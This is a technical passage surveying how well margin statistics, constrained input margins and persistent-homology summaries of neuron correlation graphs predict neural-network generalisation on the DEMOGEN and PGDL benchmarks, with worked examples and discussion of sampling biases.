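Jiang and colleagues also fitted one regression to all 756 networks and got a held-out $R^2$ of 0.93, so a single set of coefficients works across these architectures and datasets. But the fit included networks from all three groups. They do not report the harder test of fitting the regression on two groups and predicting the third. Pooling may also inflate the score, since some of the variation in the generalisation gap is then between groups rather than within them.

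Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019), in *Towards Task and Architecture-Independent Generalization Gap Predictors*, tested whether a predictor works on versions of a toy problem that it was not fitted to. They trained up to 13,500 small fully connected networks to separate two interleaved spirals of points, in 27 versions that varied the number of loops, the noise and the amount of data. They squashed negative margins into a limited range instead of dropping them, and summed each statistic over the layers. With a separate linear regression for each version, the held-out $R^2$ was 0.956, close to the DEMOGEN results. With a single linear regression for all versions, it was only 0.390, and 0.338 on versions absent from the fit. A recurrent network, which reads the layers' statistics one after another, reached 0.555 on the absent versions.

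Tightly coiled spirals leave less room between the classes, so a margin that is large for one dataset is small for another. Someone with a new dataset and no other networks trained on it could expect much worse predictions than the DEMOGEN scores suggest, at least from a linear regression.

### Shared designs and near-copies

The networks in each DEMOGEN group share a basic design, and sets of two or three have the same settings and differ only in random seed. Unterthiner and colleagues noticed that the random splits did not keep these sets together, so most held-out networks had a counterpart with the same settings among the networks used for fitting. The variance of the generalisation gap is about $10^{-5}$ among networks with the same settings, against $10^{-3}$ among all networks. On those figures, one could predict a held-out network's gap with an $R^2$ of about 0.98 by copying its counterpart's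 gap, without measuring any margins.

A linear regression with 20 statistics cannot memorise the gaps for a hundred combinations of settings, so the leak probably did less harm than this figure might suggest. Yak and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because the linear regression's $R^2$ stayed at 0.956 when they split their networks so that no combination of settings appeared on both sides of the split. But their networks had at most four hidden layers of 16 neurons, and nobody seems to have repeated the DEMOGEN fits with such a split.

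Training accuracy is a more serious concern, because DEMOGEN lets it vary. Of the 20 statistics, the lower fence at the input has the strongest association with the gap in the convolutional group, and it alone explains about 59% of the gap's variation. The lower fence is often the smallest positive margin. A network that misclassifies many training images is likely to classify others correctly by only a small margin, whereas a network that has fitted every image may have large margins on all of them. The lower fence could therefore partly reflect training accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compare their signature only with other margin measures, not with a regression on training accuracy or the training settings. Later retests on PGDL, where training accuracy is nearly constant, largely rule out this explanation.

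### Selecting and training for large margins

In *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages*, Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2025) use margins to choose between networks rather than to predict a gap in percentage points. They trained a detector of doctored photographs 200 times with varied settings and kept the 138 versions that reached at least 75% accuracy. They then tested these versions on 20 altered copies of the test images, each with its own combination of denoising, sharpening and compression. Their gap is the accuracy lost on the altered images, so it measures robustness to a change in the data.

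Detectors with larger hidden margins on the training images tended to lose less accuracy. The relationship was clear for margins at the first and last layers, but absent in between. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues recommend training several versions and keeping the one with the largest margins. They show plots but give no correlation coefficient. With one of their two ways of combining the statistics, however, the accuracy loss grew with the margin among the networks with the largest margins, and their recommendation would select one of these networks.

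Elsayed and colleagues come closer to a causal test by deliberately changing the margins, using a training loss that penalises small margins at several layers. On MNIST with 80% of the labels randomly changed, this loss raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4%. On CIFAR-10 with only 1% or 5% of the training data, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Larger margins, or something else that the loss changed along with them, seem to help when data is scarce or badly labelled. With the full, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training set, the average estimated input margin on test images rose from about 70 to about 100, but accuracy stayed at around 90%.

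## Where margins fail to predict, and the constrained margin

PGDL is a stricter test of margins than DEMOGEN, because its networks hardly differ in training accuracy. Mouton repeated the regression separately for each of the eight tasks, using normalised margins from the first, middle and last convolutional layers. He left out the middle layer in Tasks 1 and 8, where some networks have only two convolutional layers. For each task, he fitted the regression on two-thirds of the networks, scored it on the remaining third, and averaged the scores over 15 splits. The table gives the held-out $R^2$ with five statistics per layer, as in the original method, and with only two.

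| Task | Networks used for fitting | Five statistics per layer | Two statistics per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 42 | −0.85 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 32 | −0.27 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 42 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

With five statistics, $R^2$ is between 0.93 and 0.96 on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, about as high as on DEMOGEN. Differences in training accuracy can hardly explain these scores, but differences in depth, dropout and other settings might. Mouton did not rule this out by comparing the margins with a regression on those settings. On Tasks 5 and 7, the same method does worse than always predicting the average.

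### Too many statistics for too few networks

Much of the failure comes from the regression rather than the margins. Five statistics at three layers require 15 coefficients and a constant, and Task 9 has only 21 networks to fit them on. Mouton also tried adding the input layer, which makes 21 unknowns for 21 networks. A regression of that size can match every network it was fitted on exactly, even if the statistics are noise, and its predictions for other networks can be very inaccurate. The held-out $R^2$ on Task 9 averaged −2,215.

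Keeping only the third quartile and the upper fence at each layer raised that figure to 0.80. When the input layer was excluded, the same change raised $R^2$ on Task 5 from −0.85 to 0.63 and lowered $R^2$ by at most 0.03 on the three tasks where five statistics had worked well.

Mouton chose these two statistics because they had the largest coefficients in the earlier regressions. Those regressions used the same networks, so the new scores are probably a little optimistic. Large coefficients are also an unreliable guide to which statistics are useful, as in the DEMOGEN regressions. With input margins alone on Task 1, cutting the statistics from five to two lowered $R^2$ from 0.60 to 0.13, so the three discarded statistics must have carried useful information there.

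Predictions remain poor on Tasks 7 and 8. Mouton attributes this to their narrow ranges of test accuracy, 7.0 and 3.2 points respectively. If accuracies were evenly spread over each range, the typical error on Task 8 would be about 0.8 points, lower than the 1.5 points on Task 1, where $R^2$ is 0.93. But always guessing the average accuracy on Task 8 would give a typical error of about 0.9 points, so the margins add very little.

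### Which layer to measure

The regression needs other networks from the same task with known test accuracies. Without them, one has to reduce the margins to a single number, and Mouton used the mean. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the mean margin and test accuracy, so a positive value means networks with larger mean margins tend to be more accurate.

| Task | Input | First hidden layer | Last hidden layer | Mean of all hidden layers |
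|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The first layer is best on average, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly, against 68% for the last. But the last layer is much better than the first on Task 1 and nearly useless on Task 4. The last layer does better on both tasks with VGG-like networks, 1 and 8, but two tasks are too few to establish a rule, so someone with a new collection of networks would not know in advance which layer to measure.

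Averaging over layers does not solve the problem. On Task 4, the average over the first, middle and last layers has a $\tau$ of only 0.18, although a regression on the same three layers reaches an $R^2$ of 0.93. The regression can give each layer a different weight, even a negative one, whereas using a plain average assumes that a larger margin predicts better generalisation at every layer.

Input margins do worst, and one of their few good results, their $\tau$ on Task 2, is misleading. It is almost the same as the first hidden layer's, but their CMI score is only 6, compared with 37 for the hidden layer. Input margins order the Task 2 networks perfectly when only depth differs and almost perfectly when only dropout differs, but they do slightly worse than chance when only batch size differs. CMI is calculated with the least favourable choice of which settings to hold fixed, so a measure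 that works for only some settings scores lower.

### Which changes break the ranking

Mouton also computed the granulated Kendall coefficient, which compares networks that differ in a single setting. These are the results for margins at the first hidden layer. A dash means the task does not vary that setting.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | – | – | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.83 | – | 0.19 | – |
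| Batch size | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.50 |
| Weight decay | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Dropout | 0.42 | 0.96 | – | – | −0.53 | −0.08 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Depth | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.56 | −0.27 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Width | −0.08 | – | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.25 | – | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The ranking is least accurate on average when dropout or width varies (0.24 and 0.29), but no setting makes it fail on every task. When weight decay varies, the ranking is perfect on Tasks 6 and 9 but no better than chance on Task 8. When depth varies, first-layer margins give a surprisingly good ranking on Tasks 1, 2, 4 and 7 but a backwards one on Tasks 6 and 8. Mouton concludes that success depends more on the architecture and dataset than on any particular setting.

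Some of these values rest on very few comparisons. Task 9 has 32 networks, one for each combination of five settings with two options each, so each of its entries comes from 16 pairs. A value of 0.38 means that 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, and random guessing would get at least 11 right about one time in ten.

### More exact distances

All these results use the first-order estimate of the margin, which can be inaccurate. Mouton therefore adapted DeepFool, an algorithm for finding small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. DeepFool applies the first-order estimate repeatedly, moving the point towards the boundary and recomputing the gradients each time. Mouton's version takes smaller steps and moves back if it overshoots, and it found closer boundary points than a general-purpose optimiser did.

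By this standard, the first-order estimate of the input margin was too large on average for all ten networks he checked from Task 1, and nearly right for ten from Task 4. Correcting the estimate hardly improved the rankings, so errors in it are not the main reason margins fail. At the first hidden layer, the average $\tau$ rose from 0.51 to 0.53, or 0.52 with the finest steps. At the input, it rose from 0.24 to 0.26, then fell to 0.19 with the finest steps.

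### Mislabelled and corrupted training images

A mean margin also mixes different kinds of training images. To separate them, Mouton trained networks of varying width on three versions each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first was clean. In the second, he gave 20% of the MNIST images and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels. In the third, he kept the labels but replaced the same shares of images with random noise that matched each original image's average brightness and contrast. He then used a slow but precise optimiser to measure each network's input margins on 10,000 training images.

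Wider networks had larger mean margins and generalised better in all three versions, so input margins can predict generalisation when only width varies. Within a network, corrupted images had smaller margins than clean ones, whether they had wrong labels or were noise. Wrong labels also made the margins of clean images much smaller, and accuracy on new images dropped noticeably. Noise images left the margins of clean images almost unchanged in wide networks, and accuracy dropped far less.

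A network with a small mean margin can therefore still generalise well. Suppose a network's margins average 1 on clean training images and 0.4 on noise images. If a fifth of the training set is noise, the overall mean is 0.88. This network looks worse than one trained only on clean images with a mean margin of 0.95, although it may classify new images just as well. Comparing means is safest among networks that have fitted the same training images. Networks within a PGDL task have largely done so, so noise probably does not explain the failures there.

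The reason wrong labels shrink margins is only partly clear. An image's margin can't exceed its distance to the nearest image with a different label, because the boundary has to pass between the two. On MNIST, wrong labels lowered this limit for many images. But actual margins were about a tenth of the limit, and the limit explained only 17% of their variation in the widest MNIST network and 11% in the widest CIFAR-10 network. Noise images on MNIST also have small margins, even though they are far from all other images and so have high limits. Mouton speculates that once a network classifies such an isolated image correctly, further training does little to push the boundary farther away.

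In the same experiment, MNIST networks with a wider single hidden layer generalised better but had smaller normalised hidden margins, so the margins ranked the networks in the wrong order. Without normalisation, the margins stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width. The total variance used for normalisation is the sum of the neurons' variances, so widening a layer can increase it even if the distance to the boundary does not change.

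### Searching only where the images vary

Using input margins avoids having to choose a layer or normalise, because all networks in a task share the same input space. *Input margins can predict generalization too* argues that these margins usually fail to predict generalisation because the nearest boundary lies in an irrelevant direction. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are always black. A network might have a tiny margin because its answer changes when those pixels turn slightly grey, but this would not affect its accuracy on new digits, which also have black borders.

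The paper's solution is to search for the boundary only along the leading principal components of the training images. These are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Let the rows of the matrix $P_m$ be the first $m$ components, each of length 1. The first-order estimate of the constrained margin is

$$\hat d_m(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\big\|P_m\big(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\big)\big\|}.$$

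The derivation is the same as for the ordinary estimate, except that an allowed step has the form $P_m^{\top}\beta$. Its length is $\|\beta\|$ because the components are perpendicular and have length 1. The only change in the resulting estimate is the factor $P_m$, which keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the chosen components.

Suppose images have two coordinates and vary mostly along the first. Two networks each have a score difference of 3 at some image, with gradients of (0.5, 6) and (1.5, 6). Their ordinary margins are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Along the first coordinate alone, the margins are 3/0.5 = 6 and 3/1.5 = 2. The ordinary margin hardly reflects the second network's threefold greater sensitivity to the kind of variation that new images will show.

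Real networks resemble this example. Mouton examined the nearest boundary points for 12 networks from four tasks. The leading components, which hold 70% of the images' variance, accounted for less than about 1% of the movement towards the boundary. The trailing components, which hold the last 1% of the variance, generally accounted for 40% to 80% of the movement.

To choose $m$, he plotted the variance of each component in decreasing order and took the point where the curve bends from steep to flat. This gave between three and eight components, out of 784 for the clothing images and 3,072 for the other images. The full measure uses the adapted DeepFool search instead of a single estimate.

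1. Start at a correctly classified training image. For every other class, compute the score difference and its gradient, and keep the part of the gradient along the $m$ components.
2. Estimate the constrained distance to each class's boundary and pick the closest.
3. Move a quarter of the estimated distance towards that boundary, and reset any pixel that leaves its permitted range.
4. Repeat from the new point until the distance from the original image hardly changes, or for at most 100 steps.
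5. Average the final distances over 5,000 training images, or over all of them if there are fewer.

### Results on PGDL

In this table, the input and hidden margins also come from the DeepFool search. The hidden margins are from the first layer, which was the best choice in hindsight.

| Task | Input, $\tau$ | Hidden, $\tau$ | Constrained, $\tau$ | Hidden, CMI | Constrained, CMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
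| 1 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 9.6 | 39.5 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 36.1 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 34.4 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | −0.24 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 5.3 | 30.7 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| 8 | −0.19 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 13.4 |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 27.3 | 51.5 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 16.7 | 28.1 |

Constrained margins order about 83% of pairs correctly on average, and they beat hidden margins on six of the eight tasks. They are also more consistent across settings. Of the 44 combinations of task and varied setting, input margins predict the wrong direction in 14, margins at the first hidden layer in six, and constrained margins in two.

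On the four final tasks, the constrained margin has an average CMI score of 27.19. The competition's winner scored 22.92, and a later measure by Schiff and colleagues, based on accuracy on blended images, scored 24.18. If all groups of networks were alike, the constrained margin would order about 80% of pairs correctly and the winner 77%, so the lead is modest. Mouton did not use the final tasks to develop the measure, so its score is more trustworthy. Accuracy on artificially generated images may still predict better, since it averaged 50.9 on Tasks 1 to 5, where the constrained margin averages 29.1.

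Unlike ordinary margins, constrained margins benefit greatly from the more exact search. With only the first-order estimate, constrained margins have an average CMI score of 17.6 over all eight tasks, barely above the 16.8 of hidden margins estimated the same way.

The choice of directions matters too. On Tasks 1 and 6, Mouton repeated the search with successive sets of ten components. The leading ten predicted accuracy best, and much better than ten picked at random, while later sets did far worse. Adding more components to the leading ten gradually lowered $\tau$ to the level of ordinary input margins. An ordinary boundary point is also indistinguishable from the original photograph, whereas a constrained one may have a different colour or a blacked-out region.

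The best margin predictor on PGDL measures distances between images in pixel space, so it is not a summary of activations. It may still help explain why hidden margins predict generalisation better than ordinary input margins. Mouton suspects that hidden layers act as a kind of feature selector, suppressing irrelevant directions so that ordinary distances become more meaningful. He tested the constraint only at the input, so it is unclear whether it would also improve hidden margins.

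### Where the constrained margin fails

The constrained margin fails most clearly on Task 5, where its $\tau$ is 0.22, about half that of ordinary input margins. It reaches 0.66 on Task 4, which differs only in using batch normalisation. The choice of $m$ explains at most part of the failure. With the first-order estimate, the best $\tau$ on Task 5 was 0.40, with 270 components, whereas two to five were best on Tasks 1, 2 and 4. Mouton has no explanation for this. He could not check whether batch normalisation matters elsewhere, because the organisers had merged it into the networks' weights and no longer remembered which other tasks used it.

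In Task 1, the relationship between constrained margin and test accuracy differs between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six, so the same margin can correspond to different accuracies at different depths. This mainly affects predictions of accuracy in percentage points, because the measure still correctly orders most pairs of networks that differ only in depth.

The method also assumes that the directions in which images vary most are the ones that matter for classification. Mouton constructs a case where this assumption fails. Each data point has a first coordinate of 1 or −1, depending on its class, and its other coordinates are random noise. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is always right, and every point is 1 unit from its boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the leading component follows the first coordinate and the constrained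 margin is about 1. If the standard deviation is 10, the leading component runs almost parallel to the boundary, so the constrained margin becomes very large, although the classifier and its ordinary margin have not changed.

The strong results on most PGDL tasks suggest that this is not typical of small photographs. Datasets whose classes differ only in fine detail may be closer to this case, because large differences in lighting or background could dominate the leading components.

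### Larger networks and shifted data

Mouton's networks have at most 12 convolutional layers and classify small images. He left out residual networks because they required too much computation, and he did not test transformers. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) is a broader benchmark that compares candidate predictors across architectures, on ordinary test data and on data from a shifted distribution. Its candidates include the inverse of the tenth-percentile output margin and ratios of weight size to that margin. These depend on the low end of the margin distribution, whereas Mouton's regressions relied mainly on the upper end.

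Output margins need little enough computation to be practical for large models, but they have predicted generalisation poorly on PGDL. In Mouton's comparison, an output margin normalised by the spread of the first layer's activations averaged a CMI score of only 6.5 on the four final tasks.

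## Computing persistent homology from activations

The main topological predictors of the generalisation gap apply persistent homology to the column cloud, in which each neuron is a point. Unlike margins, they do not use class labels or the network's decision boundary. Corneanu, Escalera and Martinez predicted the gap this way in 2020, and Ballester and colleagues extended the method to networks with too many neurons for a direct calculation.

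### Simplices, components and loops

Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as the number of pieces and holes. A finite set of points is just separate pieces, so we first have to build a shape on it. The building blocks are simplices: a point, an edge between two points, a filled triangle on three points, a solid tetrahedron on four, and so on in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that includes all the faces of its members, so a complex that contains a filled triangle also contains its three edges and three corners.

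A component is a set of points connected by paths of edges. A loop is a closed path of edges around a hole. Three edges in a triangle form a loop, but filling in the triangle closes the hole, so the loop no longer counts. The Betti number $b_0$ is the number of components, $b_1$ is the number of independent loops, and $b_2$ is the number of enclosed cavities, like the inside of a hollow ball. A figure of eight has one component and two loops.

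Counting loops is a problem in linear algebra. A cycle is a set of edges in which an even number of edges meet at every point, and the sum of two cycles consists of the edges that belong to exactly one of them. The outline of a filled triangle is a cycle without a hole, so outlines and their sums do not count as loops. With $V$ points, $E$ edges and $T$ independent triangle outlines,

$$b_1 = (E - V + b_0) - T,$$

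where the bracket is the number of independent cycles. The four sides of a square give 4 − 4 + 1 = 1 cycle and no triangles, so there is one loop. Adding a diagonal and the two filled triangles beside it gives two cycles and two outlines, so there is none.

### From distances to a persistence diagram

The Vietoris–Rips complex at scale $t$ contains every set of points whose pairwise distances are all at most $t$. An edge appears when $t$ reaches its length, and a filled triangle appears with its longest edge. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) also describes the Čech complex, which includes a set of points if the balls of radius $t/2$ around them share a point. The Čech complex requires a surrounding space for the balls, but the Vietoris–Rips complex can be built from pairwise distances alone. For neurons, these distances come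 from the functional graph, where two neurons whose activations have correlation $r$ are at distance $d = 1 - |r|$.

As $t$ grows, the complex only gains simplices, so one can follow each component and loop from the scale at which it appears (its birth, $b$) to the scale at which it merges or fills in (its death, $d$). The persistence diagram lists these $(b, d)$ pairs separately for components (dimension 0) and loops (dimension 1). When the pairs are plotted in a plane, short-lived features lie close to the diagonal $b = d$.

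If each neuron in a ring of four has a correlation of 0.6 with each of its two neighbours and 0.3 with the neuron opposite, then neighbours are 0.4 apart and opposite neurons are 0.7 apart.

| Scale $t$ | Edges | Filled triangles | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 to just below 0.7 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All four sides of the ring appear at 0.4. If we add them one at a time, the first three each merge two components, and the fourth closes a loop because it connects neurons already in the same component. No triangle fills the loop yet, because any three of the neurons include an opposite pair, and opposite pairs are not yet connected. At 0.7 both diagonals appear, along with all four triangles. The six edges form three independent cycles, and the four triangles have three independent outlines (the fourth is the sum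 of the others), so no loop remains. The diagram has three components with birth 0 and death 0.4, a fourth component that never dies, and a loop at (0.4, 0.7).

The correlations in a ring constrain each other. If neighbours had a correlation of 0.9 instead, no set of activations could produce the table unless the two opposite pairs had an average correlation of at least 0.8. The loop would then appear at 0.1 and die by 0.2. A ring of four strongly correlated neurons can therefore produce only a short-lived loop, so a loop that appears early and lasts long requires more neurons.

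### A distance that is not a metric

In a metric, different points must be a positive distance apart, and going through a third point can't be shorter than going directly. The correlation distance breaks both rules. In the toy table of cats and dogs, neurons 1 and 2 are different points at distance 0. To see how the second rule fails, suppose neurons A and C are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and neuron B is their sum. B has a correlation of 0.71 with each, so it is 0.29 from both. The distance from A to C is then 0.59 through B but 1 directly.

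Neither violation prevents the calculation. The Vietoris–Rips construction works for any symmetric table in which no point is farther from itself than from another point. Two neurons at distance 0 have the same distance to every other neuron, and treating them as a single point changes none of the components or loops with a positive lifetime. As for detours, Ballester and colleagues point out that the transformed distance

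$$d' = \sqrt{1 - (1-d)^2} = \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

does satisfy the triangle inequality. In the example, A and C are each 0.71 from B and 1 from each other. Since $d'$ rises whenever $d$ does, edges appear in the same order under both, and the same sequence of complexes follows at relabelled scales.

The relabelling changes the births, deaths and lifetimes read from the diagram. Under $d$, a loop that lasts from 0.4 to 0.7 has the same lifetime as one that lasts from 0.7 to 1. Under $d'$, the first lasts from 0.80 to 0.95 and the second from 0.95 to 1, so the first lives about three times as long. Both distances are equally justified topologically, but a regression on average births and deaths could give different results with each.

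Persistence diagrams are also stable, even when the table of distances is not a metric. If no distance between two neurons changes by more than $\epsilon$, one can match the old diagram with the new one so that no birth or death moves by more than $\epsilon$ and any unmatched feature has a lifetime of at most $2\epsilon$. The bottleneck distance between two diagrams is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which such a matching exists.

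### What the components and loops measure

The deaths in dimension 0 are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the neurons with the smallest total length. A standard way to build the tree is to go through the edges from shortest to longest and keep only those that join two separate components, since a component dies at each of these edges. In the ring, the tree has three edges of length 0.4, so there are three deaths at 0.4.

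This part of the topology is therefore a summary of correlation strengths. The average death is 1 minus the average absolute correlation along the tree. For 3,000 neurons, the tree uses 2,999 of about 4.5 million correlations, and it favours strong ones, since every neuron's strongest link can belong to it. (With ties, there may be several minimum spanning trees, but they all have the same edge lengths.)

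The average death can therefore differ a lot from the average distance. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons form 500 pairs, with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The average absolute correlation is 0.0009, so the average distance is almost 1. But the tree has 500 edges of length 0.1 and 499 of length 1, so the average death is 0.55. A low average death can thus mean that many neurons have a near-duplicate, even if most neurons are uncorrelated with each other.

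Ballester and colleagues argue that late deaths with little spread indicate an expressive network, because weakly correlated neurons have learned many different features, and they expect such a network to generalise better. This is plausible, but low correlation does not guarantee different features. If one neuron's activation is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and a second neuron's activation is the square of the first's, their correlation is 0 although the first completely determines the second. Neurons that respond to noise in the training images may also be weakly correlated, and they would not help with new images.

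Loops depend on the pattern of correlations between neurons as well as their strength. A loop forms when neurons in a ring correlate more strongly with their neighbours than with neurons across the ring. It is born early if the correlations between neighbours are strong, and dies late if those across the ring are weak. Ballester and colleagues interpret such a ring as a group of neurons that work together but have learned several different features, and they again expect late deaths to go with good generalisation.

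### Numerical summaries of a diagram

Diagrams of different networks can have different numbers of points. For example, the diagram of a network with three loops could have points at (0.4, 0.7), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.6). A regression needs the same number of inputs for every network, so one converts each diagram into the same number of values, called persistence summaries.

| Summary | How to compute it | Value for the three loops |
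|---|---|---|
| Births | Mean and standard deviation of $b$ | 0.47 and 0.05 |
| Deaths | Mean and standard deviation of $d$ | 0.63 and 0.05 |
| Lifetimes | Mean of $d - b$ | 0.17 |
| Midlives | Mean of $(b + d)/2$ | 0.55 |
| Longest lifetimes | The ten largest values of $d - b$, with zeros if there are fewer | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, then seven zeros |
| Persistence entropy | See below | 1.37 bits |

Persistence entropy measures how evenly the features share the total lifetime. If $\ell_i$ is the lifetime of feature $i$ and $L$ is the sum of all lifetimes, the entropy is

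$$-\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{L} \log_2 \frac{\ell_i}{L}.$$

The three loops have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the total lifetime. Equal shares would give the maximum entropy for three features, $\log_2 3$ or about 1.58 bits. Doubling every lifetime leaves the entropy unchanged, so the entropy doesn't measure the overall strength of the correlations. The means and standard deviations count every feature equally, whereas the entropy and the list of longest lifetimes reflect a common assumption in topological data analysis that features near the diagonal are mostly noise.

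Ballester and colleagues also tried squaring some summaries and applying a logarithmic transformation to them. For another summary, they turned each point of the persistence diagram into a complex number and used ten coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are these numbers.

Several of the summaries overlap. In dimension 0 every birth is 0, so the lifetime equals the death and the midlife is half of it. The mean lifetime and mean midlife are therefore effectively a single predictor. In dimension 1, the mean lifetime is the mean death minus the mean birth, and the mean midlife is half their sum. An ordinary linear regression on mean births and deaths will therefore give the same predictions as one on mean lifetimes and midlives, apart from small differences due to random resampling. Ballester and colleagues list these summaries as separate candidates, but they differ only after squaring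 or another nonlinear step.

### The cost of the calculation

Components are quick to compute, because building a spanning tree takes little more work than going through the list of pairs. Loops take much longer because one also needs the triangles that fill them. With $n$ neurons there are $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ possible triangles, or about 4.5 billion for 3,000 neurons. The standard algorithm finds births and deaths by Gaussian elimination on a matrix that records which simplices are faces of which others. In the worst case, its running time grows with the cube of the number of simplices, which grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies the time by $2^9$, or 512. Real calculations usually run much faster, but Ballester and colleagues still put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons.

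Image classifiers have many neurons because a convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position. A layer with 64 filters has 65,536 neurons on a 32-by-32 image. Ballester and colleagues calculate that storing the activations of just the fully connected layers of VGG16, a standard image classifier, for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take at least 3 GB. They work around this by sampling both images and neurons.

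1. Draw 2,000 training images at random, and run the network on them.
2. For each image, find the neuron with the largest absolute activation in the whole network. A neuron's importance is the number of images for which it is that neuron.
3. Give each neuron with a positive importance $I$ a selection probability of $I/2001$. Share the remaining probability of $1/2001$ equally among all the other neurons.
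4. Draw 3,000 different neurons with these probabilities, and compute the diagrams of their functional graph in dimensions 0 and 1.
5. Repeat step 4 until there are 20 diagrams in each dimension, and compute the summaries of each.
6. Combine the 20 values of each summary by bootstrapping, which means drawing 20 of them with replacement, 1,000 times over.

Bootstrapping can show how much a summary varies between samples of neurons, but simply averaging over the 1,000 resamples gives practically the same result as averaging the original 20 values.

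Sampling by importance score selects practically all the neurons with a positive score and fills the remaining places uniformly at random from the others. Each image adds 1 to the score of a single neuron, so at most 2,000 neurons can have a positive score, and at least 1,000 of the 3,000 places must go to neurons with a score of 0. Each positive-score neuron is at least as likely to be drawn as all the zero-score neurons together. If the draws happen one after another, the chance of drawing 1,000 zero-score neurons before a given positive-score neuron is therefore at most $2^{-1000}$.

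Importance depends on the scale of the activations and correlations do not, so importance sampling loses one advantage of building the graph on correlations. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and correcting for this in the next layer leaves the functional graph unchanged, but makes the rescaled layer more likely to contain the largest activation for each image. More of its neurons may then enter the sample and change the diagram.

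### What sampling can distort

Sampling images causes the smaller problem. With 2,000 images, an estimated correlation near 0 typically has an error of about 0.02, and the stability result limits how much such errors can change the diagram. But the spanning tree tends to include correlations that are overestimated by chance. Among 3,000 neurons with independent, bell-shaped activations, each neuron's strongest estimated correlation would typically be about 0.08, so components would begin to merge below 0.92 instead of at 1. This bias matters little if most real neurons correlate much more strongly than this with at least one other.

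The choice of images may also matter little. Ballester and colleagues built separate functional graphs from the test images of each class. For the networks with the highest and lowest accuracy on a class, most of the resulting diagrams resembled those built from all classes together. Ballester and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates classes of unequal size.

Leaving out neurons is more serious. Stability applies to small changes in the distances between the same neurons, but not to the loss of a neuron along with everything close to it. In the example of 500 correlated pairs, a random sample of 100 neurons would contain only about five complete pairs, and the average death would be about 0.95, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Taking 20 samples would reduce the random variation but not this bias, because each sample separates most pairs. The bias could also depend on the size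 of the network, since 3,000 neurons are a smaller share of a wider or deeper one. A summary might then partly measure size, which is one of the confounders the CMI score is meant to remove.

Sampling can destroy or create loops. Removing any neuron from the ring of four leaves three, which cannot form a loop in a Vietoris–Rips complex. If the ring instead has a fifth neuron in the middle, with a correlation of 0.7 with each of the others, its distance from each is 0.3. When the sides of the ring appear at 0.4, filled triangles through the middle neuron appear at the same time, so no hole forms. A sample that omits the middle neuron therefore contains a loop that the full graph does not have.

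Carpay (2023), in *Sampling methods for activation correlation graphs to predict neural network generalization*, a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, compared how several sampling strategies affect the diagrams and summaries. The strategies were random sampling with and without strata (groups that each contribute a share of the sample), three methods based on a neuron's importance, and one based on k-means++, which picks points one at a time and favours those far from the points already picked. These strategies probably distort the diagram in different directions. Plain random sampling mostly picks neurons from crowded parts of the cloud, while k-means++ tends to pick outliers, which join other components late. Only some of the strategies led to accurate predictions of the generalisation gap. The sampling strategy is therefore part of the complexity measure, and summaries computed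 with different strategies are not directly comparable.

Ignoring the triangles is one way to avoid sampling. *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (2024) applies this approach, called persistent graph homology, to a network's full correlation graph.

The method sorts the links from strongest to weakest. Each link either joins two components or closes a cycle, and there are no triangles to fill the cycles. *Functional Connectivity Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the running time as $O(n \log n)$ for $n$ links, about the time it takes to sort them.

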